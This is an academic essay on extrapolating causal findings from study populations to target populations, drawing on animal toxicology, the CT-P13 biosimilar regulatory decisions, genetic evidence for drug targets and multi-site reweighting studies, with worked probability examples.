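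Simple induction solves this problem by putting the burden of proof on the person who claims that a new patient is different. It gives sensible results when the patient is only slightly outside the trial's limits. If a trial excluded everyone over 60, a doctor may reasonably expect the treatment to work in someone of 61 but hesitate over someone of 90. Guyatt and Glasziou, two prominent advocates of evidence-based medicine, used this example in conversation to show why doctors need to understand disease mechanisms. The doctor could also defend this judgment by saying that small age differences usually matter little, which requires much less knowledge.

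The rule is weak because it does not specify how strong a reason for doubt has to be. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, argues that the rule is empty if any reason will do, because two populations always differ in some way. If only a compelling reason will do, people will extrapolate too often. Reiss allows that some effects, such as the benefit of a parachute, are so large that ordinary differences between people hardly matter. For most effects, there is some reason for doubt but not a compelling one. For example, when a chemical poisons one animal species, nobody has a compelling reason to deny that it poisons humans, but species vary so much that the result may still be a poor guide.

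In medicine, simple induction often means carrying over a relative risk (the risk with a treatment divided by the risk without it) to a new population. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller argues that this practice combines a myth with a fallacy. The myth is that relative risks have a special property that keeps them the same from one population to another.

Relative risks seem to have this property in some cases but give impossible results in others. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a stroke from 20 to 10 per cent in a trial, which is a fall of 10 percentage points or a relative risk of 0.5. In a target population where the untreated risk is only 4 per cent, subtracting 10 points gives an impossible risk of −6 per cent, while halving the risk gives a believable 2 per cent. But suppose the drug also raises the risk of a rash from 10 to 20 per cent, a relative risk of 2. In a population where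 60 per cent of people would get the rash anyway, doubling the risk gives an impossible 120 per cent.

*Count the living or the dead?* (Modrák, 2023) describes a proposal by Anders Huitfeldt and colleagues that avoids this result. They would use the ordinary relative risk when a treatment lowers the risk of an outcome. When a treatment raises the risk, they would compare the shares of people who avoid the outcome. In the invented trial, the share without a rash falls from 90 to 80 per cent, so the treated share is 8/9 of the untreated one. Applying the same ratio to the target population lowers the share without a rash from 40 to about 36 per cent, so about 64 per cent of treated people get one.

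The arithmetic is now possible, but whether the prediction is right depends on how the drug works. If the drug causes a rash in one in nine of the people who would otherwise have escaped, and does so in every population, 64 per cent is correct. If it acts only on people with a particular allergy, the result depends on how common that allergy is among those who would have escaped. Choosing a better ratio prevents absurd predictions, but the analyst still needs a reason to expect the ratio to stay the same across populations.

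The fallacy, in Fuller's view, is to argue from ignorance. People conclude that an effect will carry over because they have no evidence that it won't. Such an argument can be good if someone has looked hard for a difference. Suppose that a doctor begins by thinking there is an even chance of an important difference between two groups. If researchers have looked so thoroughly that they would have found such a difference nine times out of ten, and they found nothing, the chance falls to

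0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 9 per cent.

If people would have found an existing reason for doubt only one time in ten, finding none lowers the probability that one exists from 50 per cent to just 47. Strict simple induction treats this situation the same as one in which they would probably have found it, because the rule considers only whether anyone has found a reason for doubt. It would be much safer if it required people to search for one first, and they often know where to search because they understand the mechanisms.

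A high-quality trial does not solve this problem. Fuller explains in *Rationality and the generalization of randomized controlled trial evidence* that randomised trials rank highest in medicine's hierarchies of evidence because their design best prevents bias within the study. Even a perfect trial in middle-aged men does not by itself show whether the result holds for other people.

Fuller also points out that a small doubt can be enough to change a decision. Suppose that a treatment gives a patient 10 units of benefit if the trial's result carries over and does 30 units of harm if it does not, while doing nothing is worth zero. With an 80 per cent chance that the result carries over, the expected value of treating is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2, so the doctor should treat. With a 70 per cent chance, it is (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 30) = −2, so the doctor should not. A reason for doubt that lowers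 the chance from 80 to 70 per cent would hardly count as compelling evidence of a difference. A rule of applying trial results unless there is a compelling reason not to therefore suits a cheap, harmless treatment better than a dangerous one.

### Starting from the target

Reiss thinks that researchers start in the wrong place when they first establish a claim about the group they can experiment on and then ask how far it extends. He blames this habit on the belief that randomised experiments are reliable in themselves and that all other knowledge of causes must be derived from them. In practice, he argues, an experiment is only as reliable as the grounds for thinking that nothing went wrong in it. Patients may guess which treatment they are getting, for instance, or different kinds of patient may drop out of each group.

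He shows with a short calculation how much an extrapolation has to achieve. Let q be the probability that the claim about the source is true after the best available study, and r the probability that the claim carries over to the target. Let p be the probability that a direct but less rigorous study would give to the claim about the target. The detour through the source is worth taking only if

r × q > p.

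If a direct study of the target would give a probability of 0.7 and the step from source to target is 85 per cent reliable, a study of the source has to give a probability of about 0.82 to do as well. Many animal experiments may meet that standard but, as Reiss says, 85 per cent is a charitable estimate for the step from animals to humans.

The calculation counts against relying on the source study alone, but researchers can use both studies. Suppose a sceptic begins with even odds, and a direct study alone would raise the sceptic's confidence to 70 per cent, while the source study alone would raise it to 60 per cent. If the two studies are independent, their odds of 7 to 3 and 3 to 2 multiply to 7 to 2, or about 78 per cent. The source study is the weaker of the two in the comparison that Reiss describes, but it is still worth having because it raises the sceptic's confidence from 70 to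 78 per cent.

Reiss proposes that an inquiry start with a hypothesis about the target, such as "vinyl chloride causes cancer of the liver in humans", and ask what evidence would establish it. Some evidence supports the hypothesis directly because we would expect to see it if the hypothesis were true, such as a higher rate of cancer among exposed workers or damage to their DNA. Other evidence supports it indirectly by counting against rival explanations. For example, when researchers suspected that doctors' mistakes explained the rise in recorded lung cancer deaths, a 1955 study showed that the error would have to be about ten times as great for men as for women, which was hard to believe. The hypothesis becomes better warranted as researchers eliminate more of the serious alternatives. Evidence about mechanisms can contribute, but no particular kind of evidence is required.

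A study of the source population may simply suggest a hypothesis about the target. For example, researchers had evidence that vinyl chloride, mustard gas and some other substances cause cancer in animals before they had any evidence from people. Such a study may also directly support a hypothesis about people, provided that some principle connects the two populations. Reiss takes from IARC the principle that every known human carcinogen that researchers have tested adequately in animals has caused cancer in at least one species.

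Applying this principle requires no knowledge of mechanisms, because it summarises experience with other chemicals. But it implies only that a human carcinogen will probably test positive in animals, whereas a toxicologist wants to know whether a chemical that tests positive is a human carcinogen. Suppose that one chemical in ten causes cancer in people, and that all of these and half of the harmless ones test positive in some animal. Out of 100 chemicals, 10 dangerous and 45 harmless ones will test positive, so a positive result raises the probability that a chemical is dangerous from 10 to only 18 per cent. A clear negative result in several species would be more informative, if the principle also holds for human carcinogens that nobody has yet identified.

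Reiss's approach has an advantage in cases like benzo[a]pyrene, where researchers had several kinds of evidence from people as well as animal experiments. Asking whether the mouse result "extends" to humans gives that result more importance than it needs. But his approach does not remove the problem of extrapolation. Someone still has to judge how much weight the mouse experiment deserves, which depends on how similar mice and people are. When there is little other evidence about the target, as with a programme that nobody has tried there, the conclusion depends almost entirely on that judgement. Reiss's method would then leave the hypothesis with weak warrant, which may be an accurate assessment of the evidence but does not settle what a government should do.

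### Learning in the target itself

Howick and colleagues recommend more research on methods that rely less on extrapolation. A pragmatic trial imitates ordinary care as closely as possible and excludes few or no patients. If the investigators of benoxaprofen had run one with enough patients over 65, they might have seen the danger. A pragmatic trial still produces an average, which may not apply to a particular patient, and it will always leave out some groups and circumstances.

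In a single-patient trial, also called an n-of-1 trial, a patient receives the treatment and a comparison in alternating periods and in random order. Someone with chronic pain might take a drug in some weeks and a placebo in others without knowing which was which. The source and target are the same person, so the doctor does not have to extrapolate from anyone else, although the patient may change later. The method works only for fairly stable, long-lasting conditions, so it cannot show whether a drug prevents a fatal heart attack.

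Howick and colleagues also suggest introducing a treatment slowly in the target population and modifying it based on systematic monitoring. They mention this only briefly, but it may be the most practical option for a programme or drug that looks promising elsewhere, because nobody has to identify every difference between the populations in advance. For example, if women are eating a food supplement in place of their usual meals, a monitoring team can discover this in ten villages before the government pays to extend the programme to ten thousand.

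How well monitoring works depends on how common the problem is. Suppose that a drug kills one in 1,000 elderly patients. Among the first 500 patients, the chance of at least one such death is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39 per cent.

Raising this to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 patients. Even then, one death among thousands of frail people would probably not stand out from deaths with other causes, so the monitors would need a comparison group and many more patients. They can improve their chances by watching the people most likely to come to harm, and some knowledge of mechanisms helps identify them, even though the method is supposed to do without it. For a drug that the liver breaks down, these are old people and those with liver disease.

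Gradual introduction is also unsuitable when harm is slow or irreversible. A cancer may appear decades after the exposure that caused it, and the Malaysian irrigation project helped the poor at first. Howick and colleagues conclude that doctors may have to accept much more uncertainty about many treatments, including some that have done well in good trials.

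## Whether partial knowledge of the target is enough

Howick and colleagues also use Steel's aflatoxin example to argue that his method does not escape the extrapolator's circle. To establish that phase I of metabolism runs similarly in rodents and people, Steel cites a study that included people. He again relies on human material to establish that people resemble rats rather than mice at phase II. In each case, they say, the rat study becomes redundant once the human study exists.

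They expect Steel to reply that investigators need to compare the species only at a bottleneck, and they think this reply fails too. Anyone who knows where the bottleneck is in people no longer needs to know what happens before it in rats. After the bottleneck, the two species are either alike or different, and only more human studies can show which.

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, critics of animal experiments, raised the same difficulty before Steel. In a milder version, which Trott quotes, Steel asks how "limited, partial information about the target" can show that the source is a suitable guide. The circle becomes vicious only if showing this requires detailed knowledge of the causal relationship in the target. The dispute is therefore about whether information about the target can support an extrapolation without making it unnecessary.

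### What the human data could not replace

Studies of exposed people had found only an association between aflatoxin and liver cancer. The human data that Steel uses to compare metabolism concerned stages of the mechanism, not who developed cancer. Howick and colleagues themselves complain that the phase II study used human blood samples in a laboratory and recorded no clinical outcomes. The complaint is fair, but it undermines the charge that the animal experiments were redundant, because samples that cannot show whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people cannot replace experiments in which it caused cancer in animals.

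A toxicologist who had only the human samples would know that human enzymes are poor at detoxifying aflatoxin, but not whether this affects the risk of tumours. Most of the evidence that it does came from animal experiments. Rats, which are also poor at detoxifying aflatoxin, developed tumours, while mice, which are very good at it, did not. Data about one stage of a mechanism in the target population are evidence about the outcome only if there is reason to think that stage affects the outcome.

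The argument about bottlenecks is partly right. If every influence of aflatoxin on human cancer passes through one late stage, the earlier stages in rats no longer matter. But investigators also use the rats to learn that the late stage leads to cancer, which leaves open whether it does so in people. Howick and colleagues consider only cases where this last step is known to be similar or known to be different. More often, investigators have some evidence of similarity but aren't certain. They may have found the same step in several related species, for example, or a raised rate of disease among exposed people.

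Williamson likewise replies that researchers can establish similarity without a clinical study that could establish the effect in the target on its own. His critics might answer that weak human studies are enough once there is a strong trial elsewhere, but he rejects that standard as too low.

We can test whether a source study is redundant by asking what evidence would remain without it. Without the animal experiments on benzo[a]pyrene, IARC would have had little more than the evidence about mechanisms in people. Wilde and Parkkinen doubt that such evidence alone could have established even a correlation with cancer, because bodies are too complicated for anyone to rule out masking that way. It also would not have been enough for a Group 1 classification under the agency's rule. A critic of animal research might say the rule is a bad one, but that critic would be objecting that mice are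 unreliable, which is different from saying they are redundant.

### What a marker in the target can add

An invented example shows how the two kinds of evidence work together. Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is an even chance that a chemical causes cancer in people. Researchers have tested it on 20 strains of rodent. It causes cancer in ten of them, and in nine of those ten a certain marker appears in the liver cells after exposure. In the ten strains that stay healthy, the marker appears in only two. The toxicologist then exposes human liver cells to the chemical in a dish and finds the marker. If the rodent figures apply to people, the chance that the chemical causes cancer in people rises to

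(0.5 × 0.9) / ((0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2)) = 82 per cent.

If the marker had not appeared, the chance would have fallen to 11 per cent.

The human cells show only that the marker is present. The 0.9 and the 0.2 come from the rodents, and without those figures the toxicologist would have no reason to connect the marker with cancer, so the chance would stay at 50 per cent. If the rodents had shown the opposite pattern, with the marker in two of the strains that developed cancer and nine of those that did not, the same result in human cells would have lowered the chance to 18 per cent. So the rodent study can hardly be redundant, since it determines whether the human finding is alarming or reassuring.

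The result in this example depends on the starting figure, and a toxicologist who began at 10 per cent would reach only 33 per cent. Ten strains of each kind are too few to estimate the two probabilities precisely, and cells in a dish may not react as a living liver does. The example also assumes that no one has better figures. If the marker had already proved good at separating chemicals that cause cancer in people from chemicals that don't, the toxicologist could use that record instead of the rodent data.

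The most important assumption is that the marker is associated with cancer in people as it is in rodents. This is itself an extrapolation, and Howick and colleagues could fairly say that their objection applies here too. But the assumption does not have to be certain. Suppose the toxicologist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is true, and that if it is false, the marker appears half the time whether or not the chemical causes cancer. The probability of finding the marker is then (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74 if the chemical causes cancer in people, and (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.32 if it does not. Finding it raises the chance that the chemical causes cancer in people from 50 to 70 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if the assumption were certain.

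Doubt about the assumption therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't cancel it. The toxicologist still needs some basis for the 60 per cent, perhaps experience with similar markers or the fact that humans and rodents inherited the relevant genes from a common ancestor. Having such a basis doesn't require knowing whether the chemical causes cancer in people. Without one, both the 60 per cent and the 70 per cent are guesses.

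Partial knowledge may also cover only some of the people in the target. *Extrapolation of Experimental Results* describes a case in which the people in an experiment share their causal structure with one subgroup of the target, while the rest belong to subgroups that nobody has identified. Suppose a treatment raises a test score by 10 points in the source, and researchers have good reason to expect the same effect in 40 per cent of the target. If its effect on everyone else could be anything from −10 to +10 points, the average effect in the target lies between −2 and +10. If researchers then find good evidence that the treatment harms nobody, the lower limit rises to 4 points. They would then know that the treatment works on average in the target, but that conclusion would still depend on the 10-point effect found in the source study.

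### When checking the assumptions reveals the effect

Khosrowi makes a narrower charge of redundancy against econometric methods that reweight a trial's result much as the simplest transport formula does. Khosrowi points out that populations can differ in three ways: in how common a characteristic is, in how strongly it changes the effect, and in whether the causal links exist at all. Reweighting corrects for the first difference and assumes that the populations are alike in the other two respects.

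His example is the effect of schooling on pupils' performance, which may depend on whether they also get supplementary teaching. In a simplified version of his equation,

effect of schooling = b + (g × W),

where W is the number of hours of supplementary teaching a week, b is the effect of schooling without any, and g is what each hour adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that b is 4 points and g is 2. Pupils in the source get three hours, so schooling raises their scores by 10 points. Pupils in the target get one hour, so reweighting predicts 6 points. But Khosrowi imagines a target where classmates stigmatise pupils who need extra help, and those pupils lose confidence and do worse in tests. If g is −2 there, the true effect is 2 points, and at three hours a week schooling would lower scores.

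To rule this out, the analyst must learn about g in the target. Existing data may not reveal g, or may do so only under strong assumptions. An experiment that varied both schooling and supplementary teaching would measure g, but it would also measure the effect of schooling, which the analyst was hoping to predict. The same problem arises when the analyst checks the causal links. If schooling improves scores only through an intermediate step, the analyst could confirm in the target that schooling changes the step and that the step changes scores. But the analyst would then have learned, from the target alone, that schooling affects scores.

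Khosrowi doubts that analysts can avoid the problem by using visible characteristics as proxies for hidden differences. Many of these differences concern how people will react to a programme, and they often become visible only when the programme arrives. Analysts would also need to know that a proxy stands for the same thing in both populations, as the language test example showed.

This argument succeeds against anyone who insists on measuring every assumption directly in the target. But people can have good reason to believe two quantities are equal without knowing either of them. A farmer who buys two sacks of seed from the same harvest, stored in the same barn, can expect the same share to germinate in each, and can learn that share by testing one sack. Similarly, evidence that b and g in Khosrowi's equation were the same in both places would not reveal their values, so the analyst would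 still need the source trial.

Such evidence is much harder to find for schools than for seeds. Khosrowi mentions institutions, social norms and psychology as things that often differ between populations, and an analyst with no independent reason to think the populations alike in these respects may have to measure g. His objection is therefore strong for many social programmes, but it depends on how little anyone knows about what makes schools alike, not on the arithmetic of reweighting.

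The source study may still be useful for some purposes after an analyst confirms the causal links in the target. An analyst who knows only that both links exist there may be able to tell whether schooling has any effect, provided nothing masks it, but not whether the effect is 2 points or 10.

### Explaining an effect and forecasting one

Khosrowi also argues that Steel's comparative process tracing is much better suited to attributive extrapolation, which helps explain an effect already observed in the target, than to predictive extrapolation, which forecasts what a new intervention will do there.

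The aflatoxin case was attributive, because researchers had already recorded both exposure and liver cancer in people and wanted to know whether aflatoxin was a cause in addition to hepatitis B. They also knew much about the mechanism in animals. Economists and evaluators seldom know as much about how their programmes work, even in the source population.

Most policy questions are predictive, because the government wants to know about a programme that the target has never had. In Khosrowi's example of free bed nets, let X stand for receiving a net and Z for hanging it properly. To check the first link in the mechanism, an analyst would ask whether

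P(Z | X) > P(Z),

that is, whether households that have received a net are more likely than households in general to have one hanging properly. If nobody has ever handed out nets there, X is zero for every household and so is Z, and the analyst has nothing to compare. Surveying a hundred times as many households would not help. Steel himself accepts that "the operation of a program can be examined only where it is implemented". Handing out some nets would provide the missing comparison, but it would also begin to reveal the effect of the programme.

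Khosrowi allows that records of similar programmes in the same place might help, but only if people will respond to the new programme as they did to the old ones. His argument is about the statistical data on existing behaviour that econometricians prefer, and he does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. Interviews can fill part of the gap. If residents give convincing reasons to think they would hang the nets, an analyst has some grounds for reweighting the results of a trial elsewhere. The trial is still useful because residents could not have told the analyst how many cases of malaria the nets would prevent. Khosrowi concludes that Steel's method can escape the circle "in many, but perhaps not in all cases".

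Whether the relevant part of the mechanism already exists to be inspected matters more than whether the intervention belongs to medicine or social policy. Doctors who gave the antibody TGN1412 to volunteers in 2006 were relying on a forecast, since no human had taken it before. But the cells it would act on already existed in people, and researchers could in principle have examined them. A household's decision about what to do with a bed net, by contrast, does not exist until someone offers it one. Even when the relevant part can be inspected, investigators may compare the wrong part, as the volunteers' reactions to TGN1412 showed.

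Regulators selling broadcasting licences also had to forecast, but they could write the auction rules to match those used in the laboratory. A health ministry can do something similar by sending a worker to hang each net, which removes one uncertain step from the forecast. But unless workers also hung the nets in the original trial, the ministry would then be extrapolating from a programme different from its own.

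### How much the source study contributes

Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, rejects the idea that a source study must be either indispensable or redundant. He calls the problem an "extrapolator's bind" because evidence about the target can gradually displace the source study even if nobody knows the answer in advance. He sets four conditions for a successful extrapolation. It must answer the question asked, have enough justification, be accurate enough, and draw enough on the source study. Under the last condition, a conclusion that rests entirely on evidence from the target may be sound but is not an extrapolation.

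A source study can contribute by changing the conclusion or by making it firmer. In the marker example it could change the conclusion, since reversing the rodent results reversed the meaning of the human finding. To see how it can make a conclusion firmer, suppose that a regulator will restrict the chemical if the chance that it causes cancer in people reaches 90 per cent. Starting from even odds, studies of exposed workers would by themselves raise the chance to 70 per cent, and the rodents and the marker would by themselves raise it to 82. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, their odds multiply:

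(7/3) × (9/2) = 10.5 to 1, or 91 per cent.

Neither would have been enough alone. But if the studies of workers had already raised the chance to 95 per cent, the regulator would have acted on them alone, even though adding the rest would have raised it to about 99. The rodent study would then have been redundant for that decision, though not for someone who needed to be 98 per cent sure.

How much the source study contributes also depends on the question asked. Weak evidence from the target may be enough to show that a treatment has some effect there, which leaves the source study little to add. Estimating the exact size of the effect requires the two populations to be alike in more respects, as Wilde and Parkkinen note. The analyst then has to collect more information about the target, which may also make the source study unnecessary.

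Khosrowi thinks the problem is especially serious for the method of causal diagrams. He argues that analysts rarely know enough to say that one diagram fits both populations, and that those who do may often know enough to work out the effect without the source experiment. He gives no example, and Pearl and Bareinboim's two-city case isn't one. Analysts could have a census of New York and good reasons to think that people of the same age respond alike in both cities without knowing how they respond. His warning applies better to analysts who justify the diagram by measuring each of its causal links in the target.

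### When the circle is vicious

Extrapolation is viciously circular when the only way to check that two populations are alike is to observe the predicted effect in the target. An analyst faces this problem if she can learn how villagers will use nets only by giving them nets, or can learn g only from an experiment that also measures the effect of schooling. A larger budget would not help, because the study it paid for would measure the effect directly and leave nothing to extrapolate. Demanding certainty creates the same problem. Any unknown difference might spoil the prediction, so certainty would require knowing everything relevant about the target, including the effect.

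In other cases the missing facts are separate from the effect, and the difficulty is the time and money needed to collect them. Examples are facts about human liver cells, the ages of New Yorkers and the shopping habits of Bangladeshi families. Howick and colleagues remark that consultants who had identified every relevant mechanism in the nutrition project would have fallen into the circle. That may be true, but the planners could have found out who bought the food and who ate it without identifying every mechanism.

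Costs can still be a good reason not to extrapolate. Suppose a trial of a programme in the target population would cost $2 million, while surveys to support an extrapolation would cost $300,000 and leave a one in five chance of error. A government might reasonably choose either, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. If the surveys cost $2.5 million, it should run the trial. A toxicologist studying a suspected carcinogen doesn't have this choice, because the trial isn't permitted. An extrapolation may then be the best evidence available, even if it is expensive and uncertain.

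Supporters of evidence-based policy are building libraries of trial results. Khosrowi concludes that if using a result somewhere else routinely takes so much local research that the result no longer matters, these libraries are worth less than their builders hope. He suggests that some of the money for them would do more good if it paid for better theories of how programmes work in different settings.

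## How well the different methods have predicted

A well-justified extrapolation can still be wrong. To find out how often each method correctly predicts the effect in the target population, we need cases where someone made a forecast and a later study measured the result. These cases are scarce where people most need to extrapolate, since nobody will run a trial to check a forecast about a carcinogen, but some exist for drugs, psychology experiments and social programmes.

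### A copied antibody and two regulators

Infliximab, sold as Remicade, is an antibody that blocks TNFα, a protein that drives inflammation. Doctors use it for arthritis, psoriasis and two bowel diseases, Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The Korean company Celltrion made a copy called CT-P13, sold as Remsima and Inflectra. The maker of such a copy, known as a biosimilar, does not have to test it in every disease the original treats if regulators accept that results from the tested diseases will carry over to the others.

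Celltrion's two main trials were both in people with arthritis, who were therefore the source population. Health Canada's *Summary Basis of Decision for Remsima* reports that in 606 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 60.9 per cent of those on the copy and 58.6 per cent of those on the original had improved by at least a fifth after 30 weeks. In 250 patients with ankylosing spondylitis, an arthritis of the spine, the figures on a similar measure were 63 and 67 per cent. The finding to extrapolate was that the copy works about as well as the original.

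Laboratory tests had found a difference in the sugar chains that the two antibodies carry. CT-P13 had fewer molecules without the sugar fucose than Remicade did, so it bound less strongly to a receptor on natural killer cells, which an antibody can direct to destroy other cells. In the most sensitive test, CT-P13 also triggered less of this killing. Researchers thought infliximab relieves arthritis by blocking TNFα, which both products did equally well. In the bowel, killing cells might also contribute to the drug's effect, but nobody knew how much.

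The European Medicines Agency (EMA) nevertheless approved CT-P13 for the bowel diseases in 2013. The EMA's *Remsima Assessment report* (2013) explains that the difference in killing disappeared when experimenters used whole blood, or added serum from a patient with Crohn's disease. In a test meant to imitate inflamed tissue, neither product triggered any killing. The two products were also equally good at producing a type of immune cell that may help the gut to heal. The agency compared the products on each mechanism likely to help patients with bowel disease, without claiming to know which one does, and found no difference that it expected to matter. It also had early results from 23 patients with bowel disease, and Celltrion was planning a randomised trial in Crohn's disease.

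Health Canada considered the same difference and in January 2014 refused to approve CT-P13 for the bowel diseases. It relied mainly on evidence from another drug, certolizumab pegol, which blocks TNFα but cannot trigger the killing. Certolizumab works about as well as infliximab in psoriasis and psoriatic arthritis, but has only a marginal effect in Crohn's disease. Health Canada inferred that killing might matter in the bowel but probably not in the other two diseases. It therefore approved CT-P13 for psoriasis and psoriatic arthritis, although Celltrion had not run trials in either.

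The argument justified only a little doubt, because certolizumab differs from infliximab in other ways that might explain its weaker effect. The regulators disagreed mostly about how reassuring laboratory tests were. Health Canada thought that the way cells were handled in such tests made it hard to rule out a clinical difference.

Canada reversed its decision and approved Inflectra for the bowel diseases on 10 June 2016 (CADTH, *Subsequent Entry Biologic Review Report*, 2017). According to Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for INFLECTRA*, the company had supplied new laboratory data and new arguments about the possible mechanisms. The approval still relied on extrapolation, because the only clinical data from patients with bowel disease came from observational studies with no comparison group.

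The randomised trial in Crohn's disease enrolled 220 patients. After six weeks, 69.4 per cent on CT-P13 and 74.3 per cent on the original had responded, according to *Anti-TNFα in inflammatory bowel disease*. The *Joint Canadian Association of Gastroenterology and Crohn's Colitis Canada Position Statement* gives a confidence interval for the difference from 17 percentage points in favour of the original to 7 in favour of CT-P13. At week 30, 55 and 57 per cent of patients, respectively, were in remission.

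These results support the European forecast, but less strongly than the similar percentages suggest. The investigators had decided in advance to accept the copy if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 20 points, a generous margin. The six-week result does not exclude a disadvantage of 15 points, which would matter to a patient. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many patients. A Cochrane review, *Infliximab for medical induction of remission in Crohn's disease*, rates the certainty of the evidence as low, although the proportions in remission at week six were almost identical (43 and 44 per cent). The trial did not include patients with ulcerative colitis.

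The case provides little evidence about whether mechanistic reasoning predicts better than other methods, because both regulators used it and reached opposite conclusions. Simple induction doesn't give a clear forecast either, because its forecast depends on whether the difference in fucose is a strong enough reason for doubt. The extrapolation that the Canadian regulator refused would probably have held, which is further evidence that blocking an extrapolation on mechanistic grounds can also be a mistake.

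### Drugs that act on genetically supported proteins

The case of one antibody provides only one prediction to check, or at most a few. Minikel and colleagues examined thousands of drug programmes to see whether knowing that a protein contributes to a disease in people helps to predict which drugs will succeed. Most drugs work by changing the activity of a particular protein, and people are born with different versions of the gene for that protein. If a disease is more common among people with one version, the protein probably plays some part in the disease, so a drug that acts on the protein has a better chance of helping.

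*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compares 29,476 protein-disease pairs from a commercial database with published links between genes and diseases. Each pair consists of a protein and a disease that some company has tried to treat by acting on that protein. A pair had genetic support if the protein's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, and 7.3 per cent of pairs did. Pairs with support were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from the first human trials to the market.

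The ratio was 3.7 when the support came from a catalogue of mostly rare diseases that faults in a single gene can cause. It rose as researchers became more confident that they had identified the right gene, but hardly depended on how strongly the gene affected the disease. The advantage was greatest in the middle and late stages of testing, when trials show whether a drug works, and smallest in the first stage, which is mainly about safety. One would expect this pattern if genetic evidence helps to predict benefit.

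Even with a ratio of 2.6, most drugs with genetic support fail. About 10 per cent of programmes that enter human trials end in approval. If about 7 per cent of programmes have genetic support, the chance of success is roughly 9 per cent without it and 23 per cent with it. The ratio also does not measure the chance that a newly discovered gene will lead to a drug. Before 2020, researchers had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes through large surveys of the genome. Only one of these genes, or 0.46 per cent, was the basis of a marketed diabetes drug that had no stronger genetic support.

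Most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programmes had started, so Minikel and colleagues were not scoring actual forecasts. A successful drug might also draw researchers' attention to its gene. King, Davis and Degner (2019) partly address this concern in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, where they found that genetic evidence predicted later successes for single-gene diseases. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (2024) reports that the odds of having genetic support were 27 per cent lower for trials that had stopped early.

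This is good evidence that knowing one stage of a mechanism in people improves prediction. Steel recommends examining late stages like this one, which connects the protein directly to the disease. But a genetic link reveals little about the mechanism. It can exist when nobody knows what the protein does, and Minikel and colleagues did not take into account whether a drug should raise or lower the protein's activity. The result also supports mechanistic knowledge only in part, since a genetic link is a correlation between a gene and a disease.

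The study shows less about extrapolation, because both the genetic evidence and the trials come from people, and nobody compared a mechanism in a source population with one in a target. Most drugs enter human trials only after promising results in animals or cells, so genetic support may help identify which of these results will carry over to patients. To test this directly, researchers could take drugs that had all worked in the same kind of animal experiment and compare how those with and without human genetic support later fared in patients. They would also need to check whether genetic support predicted better than simpler information, such as how many species had responded to the drug.

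### What reweighting leaves unexplained

Researchers can test statistical methods more directly when many sites run the same experiment. They can treat one site as the source and another as the target, predict the target's result from the source, and compare the prediction with the actual result. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) did this in *Beyond Reweighting* with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, from two large projects that repeated psychology experiments.

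Researchers reweighted the source participants to match the target's participants on measured characteristics, then calculated a range that should contain the target's result. The ranges contained it less often than they should have. Reweighting would have prevented this if the measured characteristics had accounted for all the relevant differences between sites, so people with the same measured characteristics must have responded differently at different sites.

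Jin and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis of welfare-to-work programmes by Lu and colleagues, in which differences between participants explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in effects between sites. Explaining that much helps a forecaster very little. If effects typically differ from the average site by 10 points, the variance is 100. Explaining even a tenth of it leaves a variance of 90, which reduces the typical error only from 10 points to about 9.5.

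Jin and colleagues then found that the measured differences between two sites could usually at least indicate the size of the unmeasured ones. The unmeasured difference was often no larger than the measured one when both were standardised to account for how much people vary within a site.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reweighting predicts an effect of 8 points in the target site, without accounting for unmeasured differences between the two sites. The sites' measured characteristics differ by 0.3 standard deviations, and the variation those characteristics leave unexplained has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the unmeasured difference is no larger in standardised terms, it could move the effect by up to 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The forecast would then be between 5 and 11 points, before allowing for chance errors in either study.

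This pattern gives some empirical support to Huang's proposal to use measured characteristics as benchmarks for unmeasured ones. Jin and colleagues show that it would arise if two populations differ through many small, unrelated influences that affect measured and unmeasured characteristics alike. That is plausible for sites that follow the same protocol in a short psychology experiment, but less plausible when a single large difference determines the result, as it did for the volunteers who took TGN1412.

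An analyst can use this pattern without knowing the mechanism, but needs a reason to think that the new pair of populations resembles the pairs in which researchers found the pattern. If a mechanism suggests that one unmeasured factor is especially important, the analyst should measure that factor or widen the range.

### A trial from abroad or weaker data from home

Pritchett and Sandefur tested another way to avoid relying on mechanisms. A government that wants to know how an existing programme affects its citizens can use a randomised trial from another country, or it can compare local participants with non-participants. The trial gives an unbiased estimate for the country where it was run, but the effect may differ at home. The local comparison avoids that problem, but participants may differ from other people in ways that distort the result. For example, people who take out microcredit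 (small loans for poor households) may already be more enterprising than their neighbours.

Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, compared the two kinds of evidence for microcredit, migration and education. They judged each by its mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the true effect. In both cases this has two parts:

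error of local comparison = bias² + sampling variance

error of foreign trial = (difference between the two countries' true effects)² + sampling variance.

Suppose a local comparison overstates the effect by 3 points and has a standard error of 2. A foreign trial has a standard error of only 1, but the true effects in the two countries differ by 5 points. The expected squared error is 9 + 4 = 13 for the local comparison and 25 + 1 = 26 for the foreign trial, so the local comparison is the better guide even though it is less rigorous. If the true effects differed by only 2 points, the foreign trial's expected squared error would be 4 + 1 = 5, making it a much better guide than the local comparison.

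For the programmes they examined, Pritchett and Sandefur found that the local non-experimental evidence predicted better. Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, later compared ways of estimating how much more pupils learn in private schools than in state schools. Under assumptions he considers plausible, relying only on the rigorous studies produced a typical error three times as large as using each country's own biased estimate. The ratio depends on those assumptions, which he needs because nobody can observe the true effect directly.

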